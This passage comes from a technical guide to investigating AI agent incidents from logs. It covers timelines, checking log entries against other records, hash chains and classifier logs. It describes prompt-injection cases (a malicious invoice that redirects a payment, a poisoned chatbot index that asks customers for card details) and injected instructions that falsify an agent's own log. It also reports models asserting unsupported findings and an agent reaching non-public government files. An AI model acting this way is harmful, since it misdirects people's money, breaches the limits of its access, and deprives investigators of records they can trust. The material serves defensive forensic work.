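  "end_time": "2026-09-14T10:42:07.602Z",
  "trace_id": "7c1e90d2",
  "span_id": "b204",
  "parent_span_id": "a91f",
  "identity": "svc-accounts-payable",
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
  "gen_ai.agent.id": "invoice-assistant-03",
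  "gen_ai.agent.version": "2.4.1",
  "gen_ai.tool.name": "update_supplier",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_88",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {"supplier": "S-2207", "account": "GB00EXAMPLE123"},
  "gen_ai.tool.call.result": {"status": "ok", "rows_changed": 1}
}
```

The real identifiers are longer, and a real system would store the two times in a different format. The invoice text is not in this record. To find it, the investigator looks for the model reply that contains `call_88` and opens the record of that model call, which has the model's name and full input.

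### Putting the events in order

The investigator can start by correcting for the clock differences noted during collection and then sorting the records by time. The resulting order may still be wrong in places, because an agent can run several tools at once and the clocks on two machines may still differ by a fraction of a second. Parent identifiers help, since a parent span has to start before its children.

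The model inputs are a second source for the order of events. The conventions require the logging software to record messages in the order the model received them. The harness adds each tool result to the context, so a result whose own record is missing may still be in the input of the next model call. This works best for recent messages because some harnesses summarise or drop older ones to save space.

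Next, the investigator matches each tool call to its result. The call identifier should appear in the model's reply, in the tool's execution record, and beside the result in the next input. If `call_88` is in the reply but has no execution record, the harness may have blocked the call, crashed, or lost the record. An execution record with no matching request in any model reply is more worrying, because something other than the model may have triggered the tool. Call identifiers are only a recommended field. Without them, the investigator has to match by tool name, arguments and time, and may be unable to distinguish two similar calls made in the same second.

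Audit logs need to link each subagent to the agent that called it. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises that the calling agent should record the handover and that the subagent should record its own model and tool calls under its own name. If the handover record is missing, the log still shows the subagent's actions, but not which agent gave it the task. An investigator should then list the parent agent as unknown, even when only one agent seems likely to have started the subagent.

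### Checking the log against other systems

An agent's log contains both the harness's records of the tools it executed and the model's own descriptions of what it has done. Models sometimes describe actions that never happened, so their descriptions alone are poor evidence.

AgentDFIR, an open-source program for investigating AI agents, gives each action one of six labels. An action is "requested" if a person asked for it, "reported" if the model wrote that it happened, and "observed" if the transcript records the tool call. It becomes "corroborated" if independent evidence from the computer or network confirms it, and "contradicted" if such evidence shows that it did not happen. Any other action is "unknown".

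In the invoice case, independent evidence would come from the mailbox's access log, the database's log of changes, the payment system and the provider's record of model calls. For an agent that runs commands, it would come from auditd on Linux or Sysmon on Windows, which record the programs that start on a machine. If one record were missing from the agent's log, the timeline might look like the one below.

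| Time | Event | Agent audit log | Independent record | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:41:58 | The assistant opens the invoice | `call_87`, with the extracted text | Mailbox access log | Corroborated |
| 10:42:03 | The model asks for a new account number | Model reply containing `call_88` | Provider's log confirms a model call but has no text | Observed |
| 10:42:07 | The account number changes | Execution of `call_88` | Database log, with the old and new numbers | Corroborated |
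| 10:42:51 | A payment goes to the new account | No record | Payment log, under the assistant's login | Gap in the agent log |
| 10:43:05 | The assistant checks the account with the supplier | Only a sentence in the model's closing message | Nobody has searched the phone and email logs yet | Reported |

Investigators should compare the records in both directions. If they only looked for confirmation of each tool call, they would miss the payment at 10:42:51, which has no matching tool call. The harness may have failed to record the call, or another program may have used the assistant's login. Investigators should keep both possibilities in the timeline until they have evidence for one of them.

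Shared logins weaken even a good match. If five programs use the account `svc-accounts-payable`, an investigator can tell from the account name in the database log only that one of them changed the supplier's details. A match on the exact value, the affected row and the time makes the assistant by far the most likely source of the change, but a separate login for each agent would have removed the doubt.

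A missing entry in an independent log also needs careful interpretation. An administrator chooses which events auditd records, so a command missing from its log contradicts the agent's transcript only if the rules covered that kind of command at the time. The independent logs may also belong to someone else, who deletes them on a separate schedule. Infosecurity Magazine describes an OpenAI agent that gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. Nobody notified Services Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks later, when a log with a 30-day limit would no longer have held entries from the day of the access.

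The finished timeline should show gaps in the logs. When AgentDFIR cannot parse part of a transcript, it records a trace gap instead of silently skipping that part. An analyst working by hand should likewise mark missing records and periods with no entries, and should not assign a cause until someone has tested whether the log is complete and unaltered.

AgentDFIR automates much of this routine. It reads the files of twelve products, including OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex, and compares them with exports from auditd, Sysmon and similar tools. It then produces a timeline that links every finding to a line in the original file. It flags subagents with no verified parent. In instruction files that agents can edit, it traces each line to the session and tool that wrote it, which could help to find a planted instruction. It neutralises invisible characters and terminal control codes before displaying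 text from the evidence.

It is a very small project, with six GitHub stars in a recent copy of its page, and its description gives no measured error rates. An investigator relying on it can test it with its simulator, which generates artificial incidents with known answers, and should also check important findings by opening the file and line they refer to. The same developers wrote the simulator and the detector, so a good score on simulated incidents isn't strong evidence of how the detector performs on real ones.

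### Where did the account number come from?

A timeline shows that the assistant sent money to a particular account, but the company will also want to know where the account number came from. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, examined this kind of question using saved runs of agents in the simulated bank of AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection. The researchers told each agent to write a short explanation before every tool call, with a list of labels for the inputs it was citing. They call this list the Basis.

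In case rcase-001, an agent read a file containing a bill. The log stored the result as `act-01.result`, which included the recipient's account number, UK12345678901234567890. In its next action, `act-02`, the agent sent money to that account. The Basis for `act-02` contained a single label, `in-3`.

The researchers chose their cases without regard to whether an attack had succeeded, so this may have been a perfectly proper payment. An investigator of a misdirected payment would ask the same questions about it:

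- **Was the account number in the user's request?** The evidence given to the readers did not include the request, so they could not tell. A document that claims to quote the user is no substitute, because an attacker could have written it.
- **Which earlier records contained the number?** Only `act-01.result`. The confirmation of the transfer also contains the number, but the agent received it after the payment and so cannot have copied the number from it.
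- **Which of those records did the agent cite?** It cited `in-3`, and the answer depends on which record that label belonged to.

Yun and colleagues define the answer to the citation question with a little set notation. Let H be the set of earlier records that contain the account number, B the set of labels in the Basis, and m the table that translates each label into a record. The answer is

H ∩ m(B)

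which means the records that both contain the number and appear in the Basis. In rcase-001, H is {`act-01.result`} and B is {`in-3`}. The saved table has a row that links `in-3` to `act-01.result`, so the answer is `act-01.result`. Without the table, nobody can work out m(B), and the correct response is that the evidence is insufficient. The exception is when H is empty, because then the answer is empty whatever the labels mean.

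An investigator needs the table to be sure what `in-3` refers to. Only one earlier record contains the number, so the label presumably refers to that record, but it could belong to the user's request or to another document that doesn't mention the account. Across the whole study, 28 cases needed the table. In four of them the agent had cited no record containing the value, so an investigator who assumed it had would have been wrong.

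Suppose the invoice assistant had cited `doc-2` for the new account number. If `doc-2` was the malicious invoice, the citation correctly identifies where the number appears. If `doc-2` was the supplier's original contract, the citation is false, and a report that called it a citation of the invoice would contain an error that the other side's expert could find in minutes. Either way, the citation shows only what source the agent gave, not why it acted.

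The harness assigns these labels when it builds the context, and `in-3` may refer to a different record in the next run. The harness should therefore save the table for each run with the run's identifier. Neither CoSAI's list nor the `gen_ai` fields include this table, so a company has to add it. It takes up almost no space because it contains labels and record locations but no document text. If the harness never saved the table, the citation question stays unresolved.

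### How two AI readers handled the missing table

Yun and colleagues tested whether AI models would detect that the table was missing. They started with 96 saved runs, half without an attack and half from a group assigned a simple injected instruction. They used a fixed rule to select one action and one value, such as a recipient or a date, from each run. This produced usable selections from 64 runs, which covered 13 banking tasks.

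Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read all 64 cases with and without the table. An answer counted as grounded only if the supplied evidence justified it. A model that declined to answer got credit if the evidence was insufficient. Separately, the researchers compared each answer with the complete record, which the models never saw.

| Result for the citation question | Luna, no table | Luna, with table | Sonnet, no table | Sonnet, with table |
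|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in the 28 cases that needed the table | 21 | 5 | 26 | 4 |
| Unsupported claims that were nevertheless right | 12 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Grounded answers in all 64 cases | 38 | 49 | 26 | 49 |
| Answers that matched the complete record in all 64 cases | 43 | 49 | 46 | 49 |

Without the table, Sonnet declined to answer in only two of the 28 cases. It made an unsupported claim in the other 26, and 22 of those claims happened to be right. In the same condition, Sonnet correctly listed the earlier records containing the value in all 64 cases, so poor searching doesn't explain the unsupported claims. In rcase-001 it gave the same correct answer with and without the table, but the answer was supported only when Sonnet had the table.

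The table raised the number of grounded answers from 26 to 49 for Sonnet, but the number of true answers only from 46 to 49. Most of the benefit therefore came from turning guesses into findings someone could check, which matters a good deal if the result is going to court. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly show this benefit, because it would have counted all 22 guesses as correct.

Checking answers against a second model does little to catch such guesses. Without the table, Luna and Sonnet gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases, so anyone who took their agreement as confirmation would have accepted all 11. Replacing labels such as `in-3` with random strings reduced Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14, but Sonnet still made 26.

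In a related test on the same cases, the agent's own explanation did not help AI readers find the earlier records. When the explanation, the Basis and a note were added to the plain tool log, Luna's correct lists fell from 60 to 55 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63. These drops are small enough to be noise.

Even with the full table, the models gave between 12 and 16 ungrounded answers per 64 cases, depending on the model and the type of label. The most common faults were naming an extra record and declining to answer when the evidence was sufficient. A simple program that searched for the exact value and looked up the labels was correct in every case. It also declined in exactly the 28 cases where the missing table made an answer impossible.

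The program's perfect score is to be expected, because it applies the same rules that the researchers used to define a correct answer. It still shows that these questions need no judgement, so there is no reason to give them to a language model. The program's exact matching would need adjusting for real documents, because invoices often print account numbers in groups of four digits, and a search for the unbroken number would miss them.

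All the cases come from one simulated bank, and with only 13 tasks the estimates are rough. With every task weighted equally, the table raised Sonnet's rate of grounded answers by about 32 percentage points (95 per cent interval 15 to 51) and Luna's by 14 points (almost zero to 30). The researchers call these intervals exploratory. They also designed the study after the runs existed, added Sonnet after seeing Luna's results, and collected only one response per case and condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

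No human investigators took part, so the study doesn't measure whether people would make the same mistake or how much time the table would save them. The researchers also removed the table on purpose, so their results don't show how often real logs lack one. The evidence is fairly good for the narrower claim that a capable model will often fill in a missing link without mentioning that it is missing. Both models did this, and Sonnet did it almost every time.

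### Using AI tools to read large logs

Despite these results, investigators sometimes have to use AI to read the records. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to Infosecurity Magazine, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, one analyst would need almost 1,200 hours, or about 29 working weeks, to read them once. A run of the invoice assistant might have thirty records, which a person can read in an afternoon.

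The investigator should use ordinary search first, because a short script will find every exact occurrence of an account number, file hash, tool name or call identifier. A model is more useful for finding things that have no fixed wording, such as messages in which one agent persuades another to ignore a restriction, but text in the evidence can mislead the model.

Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, tested a way to make a language model's findings checkable. They used data from a phone, but the method also applies to agent logs. They converted the phone's databases into rows of text and gave each row an identifier made from a hash of the device number, file path and database name, followed by the table name and row number. A language model then searched 2,000 rows for names, email addresses, messages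 and similar items. Each item it returned kept its row's identifier, so a person could go straight to the source.

The model returned 42 items, of which 40 were correct. The later steps had similar error rates, with mistakes in two of the 26 merged records and four of the 72 links between items. The links deserve the closest checking because a false connection between two people could do more damage than a misspelt name.

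The paper also reports that the model found 100 per cent of the relevant items, but Khatiwala and colleagues calculated this by assuming that it had missed none, so that figure should be ignored. The 40 out of 42 was actually measured, though on a small number of items, and it covers only what the model returned.

One of the paper's examples shows why the identifiers are useful. The source row contains an email address beginning with "heisenbergercarro", but the model's cleaned-up version begins with "heisenbergcarro" and has the highest possible confidence score. This may be a misprint in the paper. If the model did drop two letters, an investigator would look for the wrong account, and the confidence score would not reveal the error. A program that compared each extracted value with its source row would catch the difference.

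For an agent log, the same check would require the AI reader to give a record identifier and an exact quotation for every finding. A script can then confirm that the record exists, contains the quotation and comes before the action it is supposed to explain. A person then reviews any findings that fail. The AI reader's instructions should also allow "insufficient evidence" as an answer. Sonnet rarely gave that answer when it was allowed, so the investigator has to check separately that the material supplied contained the evidence needed for each finding.

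Checking the records the model flagged doesn't show what it missed, so someone also has to read a random sample of the records it did not flag. If a sample of 300 contains nothing relevant, the share of relevant records among the rest is probably below 1 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly three divided by the sample size). In a collection of 70,000, that could still be up to 700 messages. Random sampling is also very unlikely to find a single malicious sentence, so it can't replace a direct search of everything the agent read shortly before the harmful action.

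The case file should include the reader's exact model name, its instructions, its raw output and a list of the evidence it received. Yun and colleagues recommend tying each finding to the version of the evidence that supported it. If the company finds the missing table of labels a week later, the investigator can change the citation finding from unresolved to supported, and anyone reviewing the case can see which new record justified the change.

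## Testing whether the logs are complete and unaltered

The agent audit log has no record of the invoice payment at 10:42:51. Someone may have deleted the entry, which the investigator still has to test. An investigator needs to ask three separate questions about such a log, and no single technique answers them all.

| Question | Technique | What the technique leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone change a record after the harness wrote it? | A hash chain or Merkle tree whose latest value someone else holds | Whether the original log was complete or true |
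| Is any record missing? | Comparison with records that another system wrote | Actions that neither system recorded |
| Was the record true when the harness wrote it? | Comparison of its content with independent evidence of the same event | Anything that the other evidence does not cover |

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash chain ties each record to the one before it. The logging program computes

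`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)`

where `r_i` is the current record, `h_(i-1)` is the hash stored with the previous record, `||` means joining the two end to end, and `H` is a hash function such as SHA-256. The first record has no predecessor, so the program uses a fixed starting value. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS".

Suppose the invoice assistant's log has three records, and an intruder later edits the second one to show the supplier's old account number. The hashes below are made up and much shorter than real ones.

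| Record | Original content | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant opens the invoice | `3fa1` | `3fa1` |
| 2 | The assistant changes the account to GB00EXAMPLE123 | `9c07` | `e26d` |
| 3 | The assistant closes the task | `51be` | `70d4` |

An investigator who recomputes the hash chain finds the first mismatch at record 2. Although nobody altered record 3, it no longer matches either, because its hash depends on the hash of record 2.

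The hash function isn't secret, so an intruder who can write to the file can also replace `9c07` with `e26d` and `51be` with `70d4`. The chain then verifies, and only a copy of `51be` that the intruder could not reach would expose the edit.

The end of the log is also weakly protected, because deleting the last record leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 records. The hash chain by itself exposed the changes at nine positions but missed them at the last record, which had no record after it.

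### Proving that the log contains one record

To check record 2 against the latest hash in a chain, an investigator needs every later record too. This is slow in a large log and discloses records unrelated to the case.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The logging program hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, remains. In a log of four records, the proof that record 3 is in the log consists of the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The investigator hashes record 3, combines the result with those two values in turn, and checks that the final value equals the trusted root.

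For a log of four records, the proof needs two hashes because the tree has two levels. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records has 20 levels, so the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds only one more hash. The company could use such a proof to show its bank that the log contained the account change without disclosing other suppliers' invoices. It could not use one to show that the log has no record of the 10:42:51 payment, because that requires searching the whole log.

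Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses these trees. It also uses consistency proofs, which show that a newer version of a log extends an older one without changing it (*Right to History*, 2026).

### Why someone else must hold the latest value

A digital signature on the latest hash or root shows which key signed it. If that key is on the compromised server, the intruder can rewrite the log and sign the new version. The company can do the same with its own key, which matters if the company is a party to the dispute. It could also keep two versions of the log, one for the supplier and one for the regulator, each with a valid chain and signature. In ten tests of this kind of fork, Bindschaedler's team could not detect any from the chains and trees alone, but found all ten by comparing the logs with roots already published elsewhere.

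An outside copy of the log's latest hash protects only the records that existed when the company sent it. If the company sends the hash to an external auditor every hour on the hour, an intruder who takes over the server at 10:50 can rewrite the record from 10:42 before the next hash is sent at 11:00. Sending the hash more often shortens this window.

Changing the secret key after every record also helps. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, built Nitro, a Linux logger that overwrites the old key with a new one after each record. An intruder who arrives at 10:50 has no key for the 10:42 record, but can still write false records from 10:50 on.

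The outside holder can be an auditor, a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits and see a case for a blockchain mainly when the parties have not agreed on a trusted intermediary. They estimated that publishing one root per 100 events, for 100,000 events, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. A company and its bank can probably agree on a timestamping service and do without a blockchain.

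### A valid chain can protect a false log

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding harness's log and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain still verified in all 28 runs. Comparing the log with a ledger the researchers kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsifications.

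*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves the general point by comparing two possible histories. Take payments as an example. In one history, the agent makes two approved payments. In the other, it also makes an unapproved payment that the harness leaves out of the log. Both histories produce the same log with the same valid signatures. A test that reads only the log must return the same result for both, so it can never reliably show that the agent made only approved payments.

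Harnesses also lose records when there is no attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, or sent an argument that the harness rejected, SWE-agent discarded the reply without recording it or the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Such failures were uncommon overall. Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading logs among 365 unaltered ones, nearly all from SWE-agent.

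Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered logs. When researchers changed one item in each of 115 logs, the best AI reader flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the clean ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered logs and 10 per cent of the clean ones.

Mechanical comparison with the outside ledger did much better. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about added or changed text in 84 clean logs. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs, until the researchers exempted harmless differences. An investigator using this method on an unfamiliar log format should expect to make similar adjustments.

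### Where to record an agent's actions

The value of a second record depends on where a system captures it.

| Capture point | What it can record | What a compromised component there could falsify or omit |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own account | The model's description of its actions | Any action, result or reason |
| The harness | Context, tool calls, results and refusals | Any of these, before or after writing them to the log |
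| A network gateway | Messages between the harness and the model or an outside service | Any message that passes through it |
| The operating system | Programs started, files changed and connections opened | Any later event, once an intruder controls the machine |

Even a gateway that accurately records everything it receives misses local actions and traffic that takes another route. Its records can also contain false information that was sent through it. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues had a harness change a failed test result to a pass before sending it to the model, so the gateway recorded the false result. The operating system had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. An exit code would not help with the invoice,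 because a program that updates an account number normally reports success whichever number it writes.

The harness log may be less independent of the model than the table suggests. Andrea Fortuna points out that if an agent can write to its own log, an attacker can inject an instruction to suppress or falsify entries. This would compromise the harness log as well as the model's own account of its actions, even if no one had broken into the machine.

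Operating-system records rarely show why a program ran. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by capturing the agent's model traffic on the same machine, where it is readable, and linking it to the program and file activity that follows. The link can break when one program acts on a file that another wrote. If the invoice assistant wrote a payment file that a separate program sent overnight, the two programs might have no common parent process. AgentSight's design does not specify how to handle this case, but *Agent-Warden* (2026) proposes tracking the connection through the file.

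### What independent logging costs and how much it misses

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the delay caused by Aegis, a checkpoint that inspects each tool call before it runs and keeps a signed, hash-chained record. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compares general-purpose operating-system loggers. The table lists both papers' results alongside those from the systems above.

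| System | Source | Cost | Records lost or alterations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Nian and colleagues | Median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call | No loss rate |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Bindschaedler and colleagues | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging | No loss rate; cannot detect actions that bypass it |
| AgentSight | Zheng and colleagues | 0.4 to 4.9 per cent more running time | No loss rate |
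| Outside ledger | Dai and colleagues | 2.78 times the size of the agent logs, reducible to 1.08 | Found 64 of 66 alterations |
| Nitro | Zhao and colleagues | 2 to 10 times better performance than rivals on realistic workloads | Almost no loss; rivals lost 31 to 98 per cent |
| eAudit | *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* | 5.9 per cent on network work, 12 per cent on file work | No loss |
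| CamFlow | *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* | 55 per cent on network work, 45 per cent on file work | 95 to 96 per cent loss in two workloads |

These figures come from different machines and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. AgentSight's range, for example, comes from three programming tasks, each run three times. Still, the figures suggest that added delay is a weak reason not to keep a second record, since a model usually takes seconds to reply and most of these delays are far shorter.

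Lost records are a bigger worry than altered ones, because if a logger drops a record before hashing it, the hash chain will still be valid. Linux's audit system counts the records it has dropped, and an investigator should save that count before anyone restarts the machine.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot audit-log gap

In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was testing a feature that relied on Microsoft 365's audit log. He noticed that Copilot sometimes used a file's contents in an answer after opening it, but the log did not record which file it had read. He had not been looking for a vulnerability, so ordinary users could have caused the same gap by accident.

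Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes the log as empty in these cases. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the audit event existed but lacked the file's name. If the second description is right, counting events would not have revealed the problem. Nian and colleagues separate these two failures. Coverage is the share of actions that have a record, and fidelity is whether the record has enough fields to reconstruct the action.

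Korman reported the problem on 4 July. By his account, Copilot's behaviour changed on 10 July while Microsoft still listed the report as "reproducing". On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from the next day. It rated the flaw "important" but declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. It first explained that customers did not need to take any action, and then that the flaw was not "critical". On 14 August Microsoft told him it had no plans to notify customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

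Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix and found that new audit records include the file details that were previously missing. The fix does not complete older records, so if an investigation covers a period before 18 August 2025, the absence of a file from Copilot's audit log is weak evidence that Copilot never read it. The ordinary file-access log is unlikely to help, because Microsoft records such access as a Copilot interaction, not as the user opening the file. The copies of conversations in users' mailboxes are a better source, since an answer may contain recognisable text from the file.

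Companies can also lose Copilot records through their own settings. Microsoft states that it logs Copilot activity automatically when a customer has auditing turned on. But SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that the feed to the company's security software silently omits Copilot events if nobody has subscribed to the right category. An investigator should therefore compare the security software's copy with Microsoft's original before concluding that an event never happened.

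### Tests an investigator can run

If the log has a hash chain, the investigator first recomputes it and compares the result with the most recent value that someone outside the company holds. If nobody outside the company holds a value, the report should state that a valid chain cannot rule out a complete rewrite of the log.

A log that goes from record 4117 to record 4119 has probably lost record 4118. Unbroken numbering is weaker evidence that a log is complete, because a harness that failed to record an event may not have assigned it a number either. Missing records can also be indicated by parent identifiers that match no record in the log, or by periods without entries when the system should have been active, such as hours when its mailbox was still delivering invoices.

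The investigator compares the times that two systems recorded for the same events. If the database clock runs two seconds ahead of the agent's, most pairs of times should differ by about two seconds. A 40-minute difference may mean that someone wrote one of the records later, although delayed logging or a clock correction could also explain it. A copy of the log's hash held by an outside party can show the latest time a record could have been written, because every record the hash covers must have existed when that party received it.

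**Billing and token usage.** Providers bill by the token, a short piece of text, and usually report totals for each day or access key. Suppose the agent log for 14 September has 412 model calls with 1,236,000 input tokens, while the provider's report has 415 calls with 1,248,600. The log is missing three calls and 12,600 tokens. Automatic retries, another program using the same key, or a day that ends in a different time zone could explain the gap, so the investigator should ask the provider for the individual request identifiers. Matching totals don't prove that the log is complete and unaltered, since one missing record and one invented record cancel out in a count.

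If the provider keeps full copies of model calls, they are a much better check on the logs than billing totals. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own ledger byte for byte. Neither billing records nor stored calls would show a payment that another program made without calling the model.

An agent's log can be checked against the logs of the systems that received its actions. In a constructed example from Zhao, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the agent's log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao calls the fourth email "undecidable" until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it. The invoice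 payment at 10:42:51 should also be classed as undecidable for now, and the next record to request is the payment system's record of which program connected.

One well-documented violation disproves a claim such as "a person approves every payment". Supporting the claim is much harder, because the investigator needs a record that is complete for the whole period and would have shown any unapproved payment.

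Signed receipts would make this comparison easier. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call sign a receipt with its own key and publish the encrypted receipt in a public log, so that the agent's operator could not forge or edit it. Figuera concedes that services currently have little reason to adopt the scheme, and an action that never reaches a participating service produces no receipt.

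The investigator can also have a copy of the system perform a list of planned actions and check whether each one appears in the log with every field the case depends on. The list should include failed calls, refused calls and several tool calls in one reply, because SWE-agent lost records under those conditions. A clean result applies only to the tested version and settings, so the investigator needs to confirm that both match what was running on the day of the incident.

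## Using the logs of output classifiers

A complete agent log can be too long to read. Many AI systems also keep a more compact record, the classification event log. It comes from an automatic classifier, usually a smaller model, that screens text entering or leaving the main model. The classifier gives each text one or more labels, such as "violence" or "prompt attack", each with a score. Software compares the score with a threshold and blocks, alters or allows the text.

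In information security, "classification" can also mean sorting data by sensitivity or purpose. AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* uses the word this way when it advises customers to classify training data separately from their private data. A "confidential" label on a file shows how the company meant to handle it, but is no evidence of what a model wrote.

### What each event should contain

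Each record should have an item identifier, so that an investigator can find the text in the transcript, and either the text itself or a hash of it. It should also have the label, the score, the threshold in force at the time, the classifier's version and the action that followed. For example, a reply that scores 0.72 passes when the threshold is 0.80, but if someone lowers the threshold to 0.60 the next day, an identical reply gets blocked. Without the thresholds, the log would seem to show that the model's replies had become worse.

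The record should also identify what the classifier examined. In the invoice case, the assistant's output was an ordinary request to change an account number, which a filter for hateful or violent text would not be expected to flag. A prompt-attack classifier might have flagged the invoice, but only if the harness sent it the extracted text. If the harness screened only the employee's request and the assistant's final answer, investigators can't infer anything about the invoice from the absence of a flag.

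### What AWS, Azure and Google leave out

The table compares the documented records of three commercial services.

| Field | AWS ApplyGuardrail | Azure annotations | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item identifier | None in the response body | Identifier of the reply | Correlation identifier |
| Label | Harm category or other rule | Harm category or type of attack | The filters that matched |
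| Score | Four confidence levels for harmful content | Four severity levels, or true/false | Verdict and detailed findings |
| Threshold | Filter strength | Not in the sample record | In a separate template |
| Version | In the request, for the customer's settings | Not in the sample record | Not among the fields described |
| Action | Blocked, masked or none | Filtered or not | Verdict |
| Text | Masked text or a standard refusal | In the same reply, unless filtered | Prompt and response, if logging is on |

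The AWS column comes from AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026). A higher "filter strength" means a lower confidence threshold, so a filter set to "high" blocks text even when the classifier's confidence is low. An investigator who took "high" to mean that only high-confidence matches were blocked would misread the records.

By default, AWS returns only the content that breached the customer's settings. Developers have to request the full output to get entries for text that passed, and even then some filters, such as custom word lists, produce none. AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* describes an optional field for the version of the guardrail, which is the customer's collection of settings, but AWS could presumably retrain the underlying classifier without changing that version number.

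AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) announced a second interface, InvokeGuardrailChecks, which returns numeric scores. These are more precise than four levels, but the response doesn't include a threshold or an action, because the customer's program chooses both. The interface also has no guardrail versions to track, which AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* presents as a convenience. A company that wants usable evidence has to log the threshold, the action and its program's version itself.

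The sample record in Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* includes the reply's identifier, its time and a severity level for each category, but no numeric score, threshold or filter version. Since Microsoft does not store prompts or replies for content filtering, the customer needs to save the annotations along with the text.

A Microsoft logging library for agents records a numeric score, the decision and a reason, but saves the checked text only if developers opt in. In its example, the program opens the record with the decision "allow" and changes it to "deny" after the check. If a program written this way crashed in between, the log could contain an "allow" for text that the classifier never finished examining.

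Google's service can log the full prompt and response, which makes its records the most useful of the three for reviewing a case. Google Cloud's *Configure logging* explains that customers turn on this logging in a template that also contains the filters and thresholds. A separate setting logs changes to the template. If only the first setting was on, an investigator has the verdicts but may not know which thresholds produced them.

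Identifying the user behind a log entry can take extra work. According to Google Cloud's *Correlate Model Armor logs with Gemini Enterprise logs*, one user prompt to its Gemini Enterprise assistant produces three log entries. The entry with the detailed findings lacks the user's identity and the trace identifier, so the investigator has to match it to another entry by session token. The same token can be punctuated differently in the two entries, in which case a plain text search may find no match.

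### Finding the transcripts to read

Suppose the company also runs a customer-service chatbot, and someone plants a document in the chatbot's index that makes it ask some customers for their card details. The wording changes each time, so a text search can't find every case. The chatbot sent 1,000,000 replies in 20 days. One person reading a reply a minute would need more than 16,000 hours to read them all.

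A classifier trained to recognise improper requests for card details flagged 8,000 replies, which would take about 133 hours to read at one minute each. An investigator can start with the highest-scoring replies and use their item identifiers to open the full transcripts. Classifier errors do limited damage because a false flag wastes only a minute, and a missed reply matters less if the investigator has already found enough clear examples to see what they have in common.

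A classifier log works as an index only if its identifiers lead to stored text. A log with 8,000 labels and no text can show when the flags occurred, but nobody can check whether any of them were right.

### Dating the change in behaviour

The same log can help establish when the chatbot's behaviour changed. The figures below are for four of the 20 days, with 50,000 replies on each.

| Date | Threshold | Flags at the time | Flags recounted at 0.80 |
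|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | 0.80 | 252 | 252 |
| 11 August | 0.80 | 247 | 247 |
| 12 August | 0.80 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| 13 August | 0.60 | 2,350 | 1,004 |

The recount shows a single rise, on 12 August. The original counts also show a later rise, which suggests that the problem became much worse, but this happened because the response team lowered the threshold. Real incidents are likely to have this complication, since CoSAI lists stricter content filters among its temporary containment measures. The team should record the exact time of any such change.

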